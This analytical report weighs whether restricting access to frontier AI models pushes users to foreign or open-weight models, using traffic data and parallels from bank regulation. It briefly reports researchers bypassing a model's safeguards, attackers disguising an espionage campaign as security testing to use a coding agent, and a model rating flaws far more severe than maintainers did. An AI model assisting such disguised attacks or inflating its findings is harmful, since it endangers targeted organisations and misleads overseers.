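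The ledger has already made independent criticism possible. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger about five months into Glasswing, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

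Given that disagreement over severity, the partners' total of more than 10,000 serious flaws could be much too high if they also relied on Claude's ratings. Outsiders can't check, because they have no list of the partners' findings. Glasswing's best-documented results come from Anthropic's own use of the model, and outsiders can see little of how the partners use it.

### Who is left out?

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. Its reach is wider than that number suggests, since Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it still has to find the flaws in software that only it uses.

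Small defenders have gained more access since then. Individuals can now apply for the lowest tier with a paid plan and an identity document. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of free Claude use for open-source developers. Public models can also do some of the work. Anthropic reported that customers of a security tool running on Claude Opus 4.7 had patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Exclusion from Mythos therefore matters most for work that weaker models can't do.

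Selected access can also favour particular firms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and for two months they had a tool that most of their competitors could not buy. A developer that wants to protect as many people as possible has good reason to start with large companies, but those companies also gain a commercial advantage. Outsiders can't tell how large that advantage was without knowing how the partners used the model.

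Foreign governments have even less control. When Mythos 5 launched, iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported only that Australian organisations might get it. Three days later the US export-control order ended everyone's access to the model, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that access returned first to a set of US organisations, after the US government approved it. An allied government that relies on selected access for its cyber defence must therefore trust the company to keep providing it and the US government to keep allowing it.

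Giving more defenders access also creates more ways for the capability to leak. An employee might misuse an account, or an intruder might take one over. VKTR ran a headline saying an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch. Anthropic now requires stronger account security in the higher tiers, along with background checks and limits on the number of users. These requirements reduce the risk, but many small organisations will struggle to meet them.

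## Do users and developers who lose access go abroad or to downloadable models?

When users lose access to a powerful AI model too suddenly to plan for it, what they do next is better evidence of displacement than a slow change in the market. Two such withdrawals have produced usable data. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide for almost three weeks. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data.

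### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to it. The order came in a private letter from the Commerce Department's export control office (Schneider, 2026, *Emergency Pod*). It was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). It barred access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

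The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this particular capability could have got it immediately from a Chinese model.

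The order also affected fairly little use. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and most customers can't have moved much of their work to Fable 5 in three days. Even in July, after its return, Fable 5 made up only 8.0% of spending on Anthropic's models among companies that use Ramp, a business payments firm. Claude Opus 4.8, which the order never covered, made up 28.0%, according to Willison (2026).

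### Traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, tracks usage on OpenRouter, where a developer can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of code. The table shows each company's share of the tokens in users' prompts, sorted by gain between the second and fourth weeks, largest first.

| Share of prompt tokens (%) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
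|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| All traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

GLM is a family of open-weight models from Z.ai, a Beijing company that released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

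The post puts the release of GLM-5.2 one day after the order, although its own timeline has four days between them. Its zeros for GLM are also wrong, apparently because they count only GLM-5.2. An older version, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion prompt tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the traffic. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from about 1.3% in the week of the order to about 7.2% in the last week of June.

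The rows also add up to 99.9% in the second week but only 95.2% in the fourth. The second-week total leaves almost nothing for GLM-5.1 or OpenRouter's many smaller suppliers, so the post's figures may cover different sets of models in different weeks.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) is a better source on the same marketplace. The economists rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly records from archived web pages and checked them against its official data. They measured how quickly models normally gain and lose customers, but did not study the June order. Any effect of the order has to be distinguished from that normal movement.

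### Why the June figures don't give a leakage rate

A leakage rate calculated directly from the traffic makes no sense. Between the second and fourth weeks of June, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion, while GLM's rose by about 1.9 trillion. Dividing GLM's increase by Anthropic's decrease gives a leakage rate of about 600%.

Had Anthropic kept its 20.7% share as total traffic grew, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, about 1 trillion more than it did. GLM's gain was still about twice that shortfall, so at least half of GLM's new traffic must have come from other companies' users or from entirely new use. MiniMax, which the order did not cover, lost 4.3 percentage points of share over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1.

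The starting week also matters. The second week included Fable 5's launch, when many developers were presumably trying it out. Anthropic's traffic in late June was about 23% higher than in the week before the launch.

The daily figures suggest that GLM-5.2's launch did more than the order to increase GLM traffic. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 late on Friday 12 June. Over the next three days, GLM-5.1 handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion a day. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion only on Tuesday 16 June, when GLM-5.2 first appeared on OpenRouter. Most of that traffic moved to GLM-5.2 within days. If many Fable 5 users had been looking for any available GLM model, GLM-5.1 should have gained traffic sooner. However, two of the three days fell on a weekend, and GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5.

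The order could at most have brought the release of GLM-5.2 forward slightly and won it more attention, because no lab trains a model like this over a weekend. Lawfare nevertheless describes the model as a direct response to the order, and Z.ai did use the order in its marketing. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports a social media post in which the company contrasted its approach with frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable".

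That attention might still have moved some users. A German company that had never tried Fable 5 could have started testing GLM because the order made it worry about losing Opus 4.8 next. The restriction would have caused that move, but the company would not appear in a count of customers who lost access. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States until the rules became clearer. Such decisions can take months, so many of them would not show up in four weeks of traffic.

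Use of popular open-weight models can also grow this fast when access to other models isn't restricted. *Quantitative Analysis* cites figures from the research organisation RAND, as reported by Reuters, that put Chinese models' global market share at 3% before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and 13% two months later, although nobody had withdrawn a leading American model.

Zhang and colleagues show how hard it would be to isolate the order's effect with this kind of data. They found that a model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released something comparable, but it also fell by about 21% in the few periods when no comparable rival appeared. Leading models face a new competitor more than once every two weeks, so a researcher can hardly find a normal month to compare with June 2026.

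### Cheap models were already gaining

US companies sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February to early July, with a peak of 46%, according to CNBC figures in Quartz (2026). The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025, so most of the rise came before the order. An OpenRouter analyst said that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones.

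Zhang and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of how much a low price can make up for lower capability. Their sample ends in May 2026, before the order. In simplified form, they estimate that

log of a model's share = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × log of its price + other factors.

Capability is in standard deviations across the models on sale. Two models that differ only in capability and price will have equal shares when

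2.74 × capability gap = 0.69 × log of the price ratio.

Suppose one model costs a tenth as much as another, roughly the price difference between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so the cheaper model can be 0.69 × 2.30 ÷ 2.74 = 0.58 standard deviations less capable and still have the same share. The average capability of the paid models that people used for programming grew by about 1.04 standard deviations a year. At that pace, 0.58 standard deviations is a lag of nearly seven months, while the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

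This calculation is only a rough guide, because the economists could not find price changes that were unrelated to quality. If expensive models have advantages that tests don't capture, the true effect of price is larger, and a cheap model could be even further behind. The calculation also uses prices per token, and models differ in how many tokens they need. In the test runs that Taboga compared, GLM-5.2 cost $712, about an eighth as much as Fable 5. Even so, price and ordinary progress could explain much of the growth in Chinese models without any action by the US government.

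Many customers don't need the strongest model, so losing Fable 5 doesn't affect them. Curt Meinhold, an American technology executive who uses DeepSeek to find business leads, told Fortune (2026) that more than 90% of users could do without Mythos or Fable and needed only something "good enough".

Usage after Fable 5 came back fits this explanation. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models had about 60% of US companies' tokens in July. If the order had driven the shift, some users should have returned once it ended. But users may also have stayed with GLM because it worked well enough, or because Anthropic's new safeguards interrupted more of their ordinary coding, which Anthropic acknowledged. The July figures are also hard to reconcile. eWeek gives a second estimate of 63% for the first week of July, well above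 the peak that CNBC reported at about the same time. Joining the two series would show a jump that may not have happened.

### One marketplace and a missing record

OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch models, and Zhang and colleagues describe its buyers as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Those buyers don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots through the developers' own apps. Both groups may behave differently. For example, a bank that has spent months approving a model for use with customer data probably won't replace it in a week.

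Even on OpenRouter, many users stick with one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that only 35.8% of applications there used two or more models in the latest month of its data, which run to April 2026. *State of AI* (2026), a large study of the platform's own records, finds that businesses will pay high prices for critical tasks, while cheap models draw heavy use from hobbyists and automated developer tools. Much of the traffic that moves easily may therefore come from users who never needed the best model.

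Other samples also show that open-weight models were spreading, but they don't show why. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, the number of customers using GLM-5.2 grew about 80-fold in the model's first full week, according to Quartz, but it started from almost nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that among businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Those two figures don't show whether the share jumped in June or rose steadily.

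A convincing test would track applications that had moved work to Fable 5 before the evening of 12 June and compare them with similar ones that had not. If the first group then sent much more of its traffic to GLM, and some of it came back in July, the order would be the likely cause. OpenRouter's archived pages normally allow something close to this test. Zhang and colleagues used them to show that models lose share within each application, rather than through applications joining or leaving. However, the archives contain no application data between mid-May and mid-September 2026. OpenRouter may still hold the records.

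The June order probably shifted some usage to other services, since people still had work to do, but the public data can't show how much. Some of that usage would have gone to other American companies. OpenAI's share on OpenRouter rose by 1.6 percentage points in the same two weeks that Anthropic's fell by 3.1.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian case allows a cleaner comparison because ChatGPT stayed available in the rest of Europe. Italy's data protection authority announced its decision on 31 March 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

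The two economists also examined whether people bypassed the block. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures had moved in the same way. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose significantly above the comparison level, as did use of one such tool. They concluded that programmers lost time while adapting and then regained access.

That explanation fits the quick recovery, but the figures for searches and use of the tool are national totals, so they don't show that the programmers whose output recovered were the ones who bypassed the block. Some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, which had been public for only four months.

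*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. After the ban, less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more code, and better code, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Because the effect varied with experience, a general fall of 50% no longer describes what happened.

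The revision matters for displacement because, if beginners worked better without ChatGPT, we cannot safely infer from a drop in output that people lost access, or from a recovery that they regained it. The direct evidence of bypassing is more useful, although it shows only that bypassing increased, not what fraction of Italian users did it.

Italy's ChatGPT block and the June order also left users with different options. ChatGPT was still running outside Italy, so Italians who got past the block had the same product as before. Fable 5 was not running for anyone except perhaps Anthropic's own American staff, so customers had to find a substitute or wait. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality and block only foreigners, some of them would probably have tried to get back into Fable 5 instead of switching to GLM.

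A provider also continues to receive prompts from users who bypass a block. OpenAI could see what Italian users typed after they got round the block, but its records would often have placed them in another country. The Italian authority had acted to protect these users' data, but OpenAI still received it and was less able to tell which country's law applied.

### Access from China

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong, as Gordon notes, but people there still use them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

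Some customers in permitted countries resell their access to people in blocked countries. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much access is resold. Developers can count the reselling accounts they catch and close, but a rise in that number could mean either more resale or more thorough detection.

When access is resold, the developer can still read and store the prompts under its ordinary rules, which is how it can discover the misuse. But it no longer knows who the real customer is. If one account carries requests from many people, the developer also has more trouble telling whether a series of odd requests came from one determined attacker or from several people with ordinary questions.

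Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can turn this limited access into a lasting substitute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build a competitor.

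The volume of copying can be small compared with ordinary use. If the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax collected from Claude averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 26 billion tokens, which is about what GLM-5.2 handled on OpenRouter every two hours in late June. At 20,000 tokens each, the total would still be less than a day of GLM-5.2's traffic there. Both averages are assumptions, but under either one, a block that stops nearly all Chinese use of a model might still let through enough exchanges for a rival to learn from it.

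It is much less clear how much of the strength of Chinese models comes from distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Officials who want tighter controls and developers who want credit for their own work both have reasons to slant their accounts. To test these claims, outsiders would need to know what went into each model's training, which none of these companies publishes in full.

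Restrictions against copying can also affect other users. Anthropic built limits into Fable 5 to keep out Chinese labs. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reports that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers and that Anthropic made some concessions within days of the launch. Researchers whose legitimate experiments keep running into such limits have a good reason to use an open-weight model, although nobody has measured how many have done so.

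### Chip controls are a different restriction

The American controls on advanced chips, which began well before the order on Fable 5, limit who can build and run large models, while access restrictions limit who can use a finished one. In June 2026 the two policies had inconsistent effects. A commentary published alongside Schneider's interview complained that Canadians could not use the American models while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models go to China.

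A Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips at home can rent them abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. The arrangement generally complied with American rules because companies from outside China owned the chips. Much as when lending moves between countries, the same activity continues under a different authority. The British lending studies could count the loans that foreign branches made, but no comparable public record covers the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so any leakage rate for chip controls would be a guess.

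Other companies got round the shortage by using less computing power. According to Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with earlier export limits. After the stricter controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save computing power. The study found this shift in published papers but could not prove that the controls caused it. If they did, they encouraged the development of efficient models, which are the easiest for users who lose access to run themselves.

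Analysts disagree about what this leakage means for the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a grey market in chips is outgrowing the authorities' means of containing it, and that people will get round any single point of control. Anthropic credits the same controls with helping to preserve a substantial American lead in computing power, but it benefits from weaker Chinese competition, so its view deserves somewhat less weight. Both claims can be true, because controls that leak can still make chips scarcer, as Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions suggests.

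Commey adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained. Once a model is published, China's chip shortage also matters less to users elsewhere. An American company can run GLM-5.2 on American chips in an American data centre, so a customer who switches to it doesn't have to use a Chinese server.

### How visible is each destination?

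A shift to Chinese models therefore differs from a shift abroad, and neither necessarily makes AI use unobservable. The table distinguishes the places a user or developer might go.

| Destination | Who can see the prompts | What outsiders can measure | Evidence that restrictions sent people there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American company's closed model | Usually its developer | Surveys and spending data | OpenAI gained share on OpenRouter in June 2026, cause unknown |
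| The original model, past a block | Its developer, with a false location or customer | Only what the developer detects and reports | Good for Italy in 2023, but without a count of users |
| An open-weight model on a commercial host | The host | Traffic by model, if it runs through a service like OpenRouter | Weak for June 2026, because GLM-5.2 launched at the same time |
| A Chinese developer's own service | The Chinese developer | Very little | No separate figures for June 2026 |
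| Rented chips abroad | The company that rents them | Press reports | Some for chip controls, none for the June order |
| A downloaded model on private machines | The user | Downloads and modified copies | None that counts actual use |

Use of GLM through OpenRouter can be easier for the public to measure than direct use of Claude. OpenRouter publishes traffic for each model and sorts requests into twelve kinds of use. Zhang and colleagues used this data to find that programming accounted for about half of the classified traffic. These totals are enough to follow a market, but detecting whether someone is planning an attack requires looking for patterns in the prompts, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. GLM-5.2's licence lets anyone run the model and doesn't require hosts to check for misuse.

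A Chinese developer's own service also leaves records, but they are in China. The developer can study the prompts, and the Chinese government may be able to obtain them, while an American regulator has no direct way to request them. If a European company sends its data to Moonshot instead of Anthropic, its use becomes less observable to the US government and possibly more observable to the Chinese government.

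The attackers in the espionage campaign passed off their work to Claude as legitimate security testing, but because they were using Anthropic's service, the company could detect the campaign and later publish an account of it. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had nothing to examine, and investigators would have had to start from the victims' networks. Many attackers will still prefer a stronger hosted model and accept the risk of discovery, at least while it performs much better than anything they can run themselves.

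Ordinary companies may also keep quiet about which models they use. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often referred to Chinese open models in their papers, while American patents almost never mentioned them. Lawyers, procurement rules and political worries could make a company reluctant to name a Chinese model in a formal document. Public records would then undercount commercial use, even when that use is legal and the model runs on an ordinary cloud server.

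Fable 5 came back under closer observation than before. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to report malicious activity to the government. This arrangement covered customers who returned to Fable 5 in July, but not those who had moved to GLM on their own hardware, and nobody knows how many had moved.

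## Which regulatory designs have limited migration in finance?

When lending has moved beyond the reach of bank rules, regulators have sometimes responded with rule changes that made moving less profitable or let officials keep monitoring the activity after it moved. The best-documented success is Spain before 2008, although factors other than its rules could explain it.

### Making banks count the vehicles they back

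A conduit is a shell company that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities. It has no employees and almost no capital. It typically buys assets that last three to five years and pays for them by selling commercial paper, debt that it must repay within about a month. It therefore has to keep finding new investors, and the bank promises to repay the debt if the conduit can't.

Conduits had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding in July 2007, twice as much as in January 2004. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) attributes much of this growth to the type of guarantee banks gave. Under a credit guarantee, a bank paid investors whatever happened to the assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it paid only if the assets were not in default, and until 2004 American regulators required no capital for that. Banks defined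 default so that investors could almost always get out before the assets were in default. The definition typically relied on credit ratings or overdue payments, which changed slowly, while half the outstanding paper came due within 28 days.

Consolidation removes the advantage by treating the conduit's assets as the bank's own. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after it went bankrupt in 2001, American accounting authorities moved towards consolidation. By the end of 2003 they had told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets.

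Two exceptions undid most of this. In July 2004, bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their risk-based capital calculations. A bank needed only a tenth of the usual capital for a liquidity guarantee. A separate test based on total assets still counted consolidated conduits, but banks could avoid consolidation by selling an "expected loss note". The buyer took on the small losses that past default rates predicted, and the bank kept the rest of the risk.

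Under an 8% capital requirement, a bank with $100 of ordinary business loans on its balance sheet must hold $8 of capital against them. If the loans are instead in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee from the bank, it must hold only $0.80. According to one industry estimate, expected loss notes covered about 0.1% of conduit assets, or $0.10 in this example. If the loans lose $5, the note's buyer pays $0.10 and the bank pays $4.90, about six times the capital it held against them.

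The growth of conduits closely tracked changes in these rules. It stalled during the accounting review and resumed after the 2004 exemption. Paper sponsored by commercial banks and backed by liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, while mortgage companies and other sponsors without the same capital rules showed no such change. Banks with less capital relative to their total assets also used more liquidity guarantees, but not more credit guarantees, which offered investors nearly the same protection but saved the bank no capital. If banks had used conduits only because they were useful for investing, both kinds of guarantee should have been more common at banks with less capital.

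In August 2007, investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper. The banks had moved the loans off their balance sheets but kept most of the risk, so they paid the investors, and only 2.5% of the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that conduit assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

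### Spain and its neighbours

Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. *Regulating the off-balance sheet exposure of banks* (Thiemann, 2011) compared Spain's rules with those of three other European countries. The table lists the rules alongside figures for conduit paper from a presentation by Acharya and Schnabl.

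| Country | Treatment of conduits before the crisis | Conduit paper by sponsor's country ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Consolidation only if the bank had an ownership stake | 204.5 |
| Netherlands | Capital for the bank's guarantees, whatever its accounts showed | 125.8 |
| France | Consolidation unless the bank could show that others carried most of the risk and reward | 75.7 |
| Spain | Consolidation in all doubtful cases | None |

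France had much less conduit paper than the Netherlands despite having a far larger economy. French banks also mostly avoided conduits that bought securities as a speculative investment. Those conduits shrank the most in the crisis.

Accounting rules alone were not enough to limit migration. International accounting standards, which listed European companies had to adopt in 2005, made it hard to keep a conduit off the published balance sheet. But most European bank regulators did not change their capital rules to match, so a bank could show a conduit in its accounts and still hold little capital for it.

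Spain's central bank both supervised banks and wrote their accounting rules. Its Circular 4/2004 required banks to consolidate a vehicle whenever an analysis of who controlled it was inconclusive. Thiemann points out that this gave auditors a strong argument against clients who wanted to keep a vehicle off their balance sheets. It also made legal drafting less useful for avoiding consolidation, since a bank now had to consolidate a vehicle if the contract left control in doubt.

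The circular took effect in 2005, so it can't explain why Spanish banks had no conduits before then. Fernández Ordóñez (2008) said in *Turbulence in the world markets*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of Spain, that the Bank had always assessed banks' risks on a consolidated basis. He also said that Spanish banks earned enough from ordinary retail banking to have little interest in such vehicles. He had good reason to credit the regulator, so his mention of another cause deserves some weight. The pattern across countries suggests that the rules probably mattered, but there are too few countries to tell how much.

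Consolidation didn't make Spanish banks safe either, because it determines whether a bank needs capital for a loan but doesn't stop the bank from making bad loans. In 2012, Spain needed European help to rescue several banks after heavy losses on property loans.

### The American rules of 2010

The United States tried consolidation again in 2010. Under the new accounting standards, a bank had to consolidate a vehicle if it directed the vehicle's most important activities and might bear significant losses from it. A bank could no longer avoid this by selling a small, precisely calculated share of the losses, and this time regulators counted the vehicle's assets when they set capital requirements.

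In *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval*, Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018) estimate that banks brought $811 billion, mostly credit card loans, onto their balance sheets under these standards, the same accounting change that sent some consumers to LendingClub. They used 4.7 million mortgage applications from 2005 to 2014 to study what the affected banks did with their home loans.

At a bank whose newly consolidated vehicles equalled 10% of its other assets, the mortgages it kept fell by 3.15% of its total assets. Refusing more applicants accounted for 0.55 percentage points of that fall, and selling more of the loans it made accounted for the other 2.6. About 83% of the reduction therefore came from mortgages that went to other owners, including government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae. Some of the refused applicants may also have borrowed elsewhere, which would make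 the total leakage higher.

In these sales, unlike in the earlier use of conduits, the buyers took on most of the risk. Ahn, Bonsall and colleagues, in *Have SFAS 166 and SFAS 167 improved the financial reporting for securitizations?*, found that after 2010 banks' shareholders no longer treated assets in unconsolidated vehicles as a risk to the bank, and treated consolidated assets like any others the bank owned. Consolidation seems to have made banks hold capital for the risks they kept, but it did much less to reduce mortgage risk in the financial system.

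### Rules for firms and rules for activities

Consolidation covers a bank's own vehicles but not its independent competitors. Regulators can cover those competitors with an activity-based rule, which applies to everyone who carries out a certain activity, rather than an entity-based rule, which applies to everything a certain type of firm does.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) illustrates the difference with a grid of three types of firm and four activities. The version below replaces the original's letters and numbers with example names. In it, one rule covers banks and another covers risky corporate loans.

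| | Payments | Corporate bonds | Risky corporate loans | Property investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | Neither rule | Neither rule | Activity rule | Neither rule |
| Banks | Firm rule | Firm rule | Both rules | Firm rule |
| Insurers | Neither rule | Neither rule | Activity rule | Neither rule |

Suppose banks make 100 units of risky loans to companies and then cut back to 40. Investment funds take over 30 units of the loans. Banks replace another 20 by buying bonds from the same companies, and funds buy the last 10 units as bonds. The firm rule still covers 60 units, the banks' loans and bonds. The activity rule covers 70, the loans by banks and funds. Together they cover 90, all but the 10 units where both the type of firm and the activity changed.

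The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans covered only one activity at one type of firm, so banks could avoid it by changing the product, and borrowers could go to another type of lender.

Applying every rule to every firm would close more gaps, but regulators may be content to let some risk move to investors who can afford the losses. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, reject the common view that rules for financial stability must treat competitors equally. *Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that there is a strong case for more entity-based rules, including for large technology companies that enter finance. The best choice may also depend on the industry. A 2017 post on the blog Money and Banking favoured activity-based rules for asset managers but said insurers would probably need entity-based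 supervision as well.

Comparisons across countries support the concern about rules that cover only banks. *Effective Macroprudential Policy* (Cizel, Frost and colleagues, 2019) used two global datasets and found that restrictions, which mostly applied to banks, led to more credit from nonbanks, especially when the restrictions were binding. The 2016 version of the paper reported that limits on the quantity of lending reduced bank credit particularly strongly and also caused the most substitution. A regulator who sees bank lending fall sharply after such a limit should therefore expect more of it to move to nonbanks.

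Some of the movement to nonbanks may be reversible. *Do Macroprudential Policies Affect Nonbank Financial Intermediation?* finds that tightening macroprudential rules raises nonbanks' share of financial assets and that loosening them lowers it to a similar degree. This suggests that some leveraged lending could return to American banks now that two regulators have withdrawn their guidance.

### Applying the host country's requirement

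The British studies found leakage through foreign banks' branches, which answered to supervisors in their home countries. Reciprocity addresses this by having the home supervisor apply the host's requirement to loans made in the host country.

The main example is the countercyclical capital buffer. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced it in 2010. A country raises the buffer when credit is growing dangerously fast and lowers it in a downturn. Every other participating country must then apply that rate, up to 2.5%, to its own banks' lending in the first country. Each bank's buffer is a weighted average:

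bank's buffer rate = sum over countries of (country's rate × country's share of the bank's private-sector credit exposure)

Suppose a French bank has €100 billion of risk-adjusted loans, €20 billion of them made through its London branch. If Britain sets a rate of 2% and France sets 0%, the bank's overall rate is 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, so it needs €400 million of extra capital, or 2% of its British loans. A British bank making the same loans would need the same amount, so this requirement gives the branch no advantage.

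European Union law requires member countries to reciprocate the buffer up to the same 2.5%. For many other measures, such as extra capital for risky mortgages, a country can ask the European Systemic Risk Board to recommend that other members reciprocate. Those members may exempt banks that do little business in the requesting country, which saves effort but leaves a small gap in coverage.

Reciprocity only partly closed the foreign-branch route. A foreign supervisor can copy a national rate of 2%, but the British requirements that Aiyar and colleagues studied differed from bank to bank, so there is no obvious figure to copy for a French bank that the British regulator has never assessed. Companies can also borrow from investment funds or sell bonds, and the buffer covers neither.

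It is hard to measure how well reciprocity works, partly because many countries kept their buffers at zero for years. *Do Macroprudential Policies Affect Nonbank Financial Intermediation?* reports cross-country results in which domestic banks' assets grew when other countries tightened their rules, which suggests that some banking still moves across borders. But the study covers many kinds of rule, so it doesn't show that reciprocity failed where countries used it.

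### Reaching lenders through their funders

A supervisor with no authority over a conduit or fund may still have authority over the bank that finances it. Raising the bank's capital requirement for that financing makes it more expensive, which may shrink the conduit or fund.

Before 2007, a bank in most countries needed no capital for a promise of emergency credit that lasted less than a year. Banks therefore signed agreements for 364 days and replaced them on the 365th. The Basel II rules, which took effect in the European Union in 2007, introduced a charge for these short promises. In simplified form,

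capital = amount promised × 20% × risk weight × 8%.

The risk weight reflects the quality of the conduit's assets. For highly rated assets it could be 20%, which gives a charge of 0.32% of the promise. According to Thiemann, Spain and Portugal insisted on a weight of 100%, which gives a charge of 1.6%.

IKB, a medium-sized German bank, had promised €8.1 billion to a conduit called Rhineland Funding. A capital charge of 0.32% would have required IKB to hold about €26 million against that promise, while a charge of 1.6% would have required about €130 million, roughly a tenth of its core capital. Conduits that invested in securities earned very thin margins, so Thiemann thinks the higher charge would have led IKB to promise less. When the conduit needed the money in July 2007, IKB couldn't provide it, and a state-owned bank and other German banks had to rescue IKB.

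Thiemann's figure of 1.6% is well below the full capital charge that Acharya and colleagues describe for Spain. Both accounts agree that Spain's capital treatment was stricter than its neighbours', but Spain also required consolidation, so its experience can't show which of the two measures kept banks out of the market.

In the American mortgage market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac similarly set net worth standards for shadow banks. The same approach might work for some corporate lending, since nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the leveraged lending guidance, but it has little effect on a fund that lends only its investors' money.

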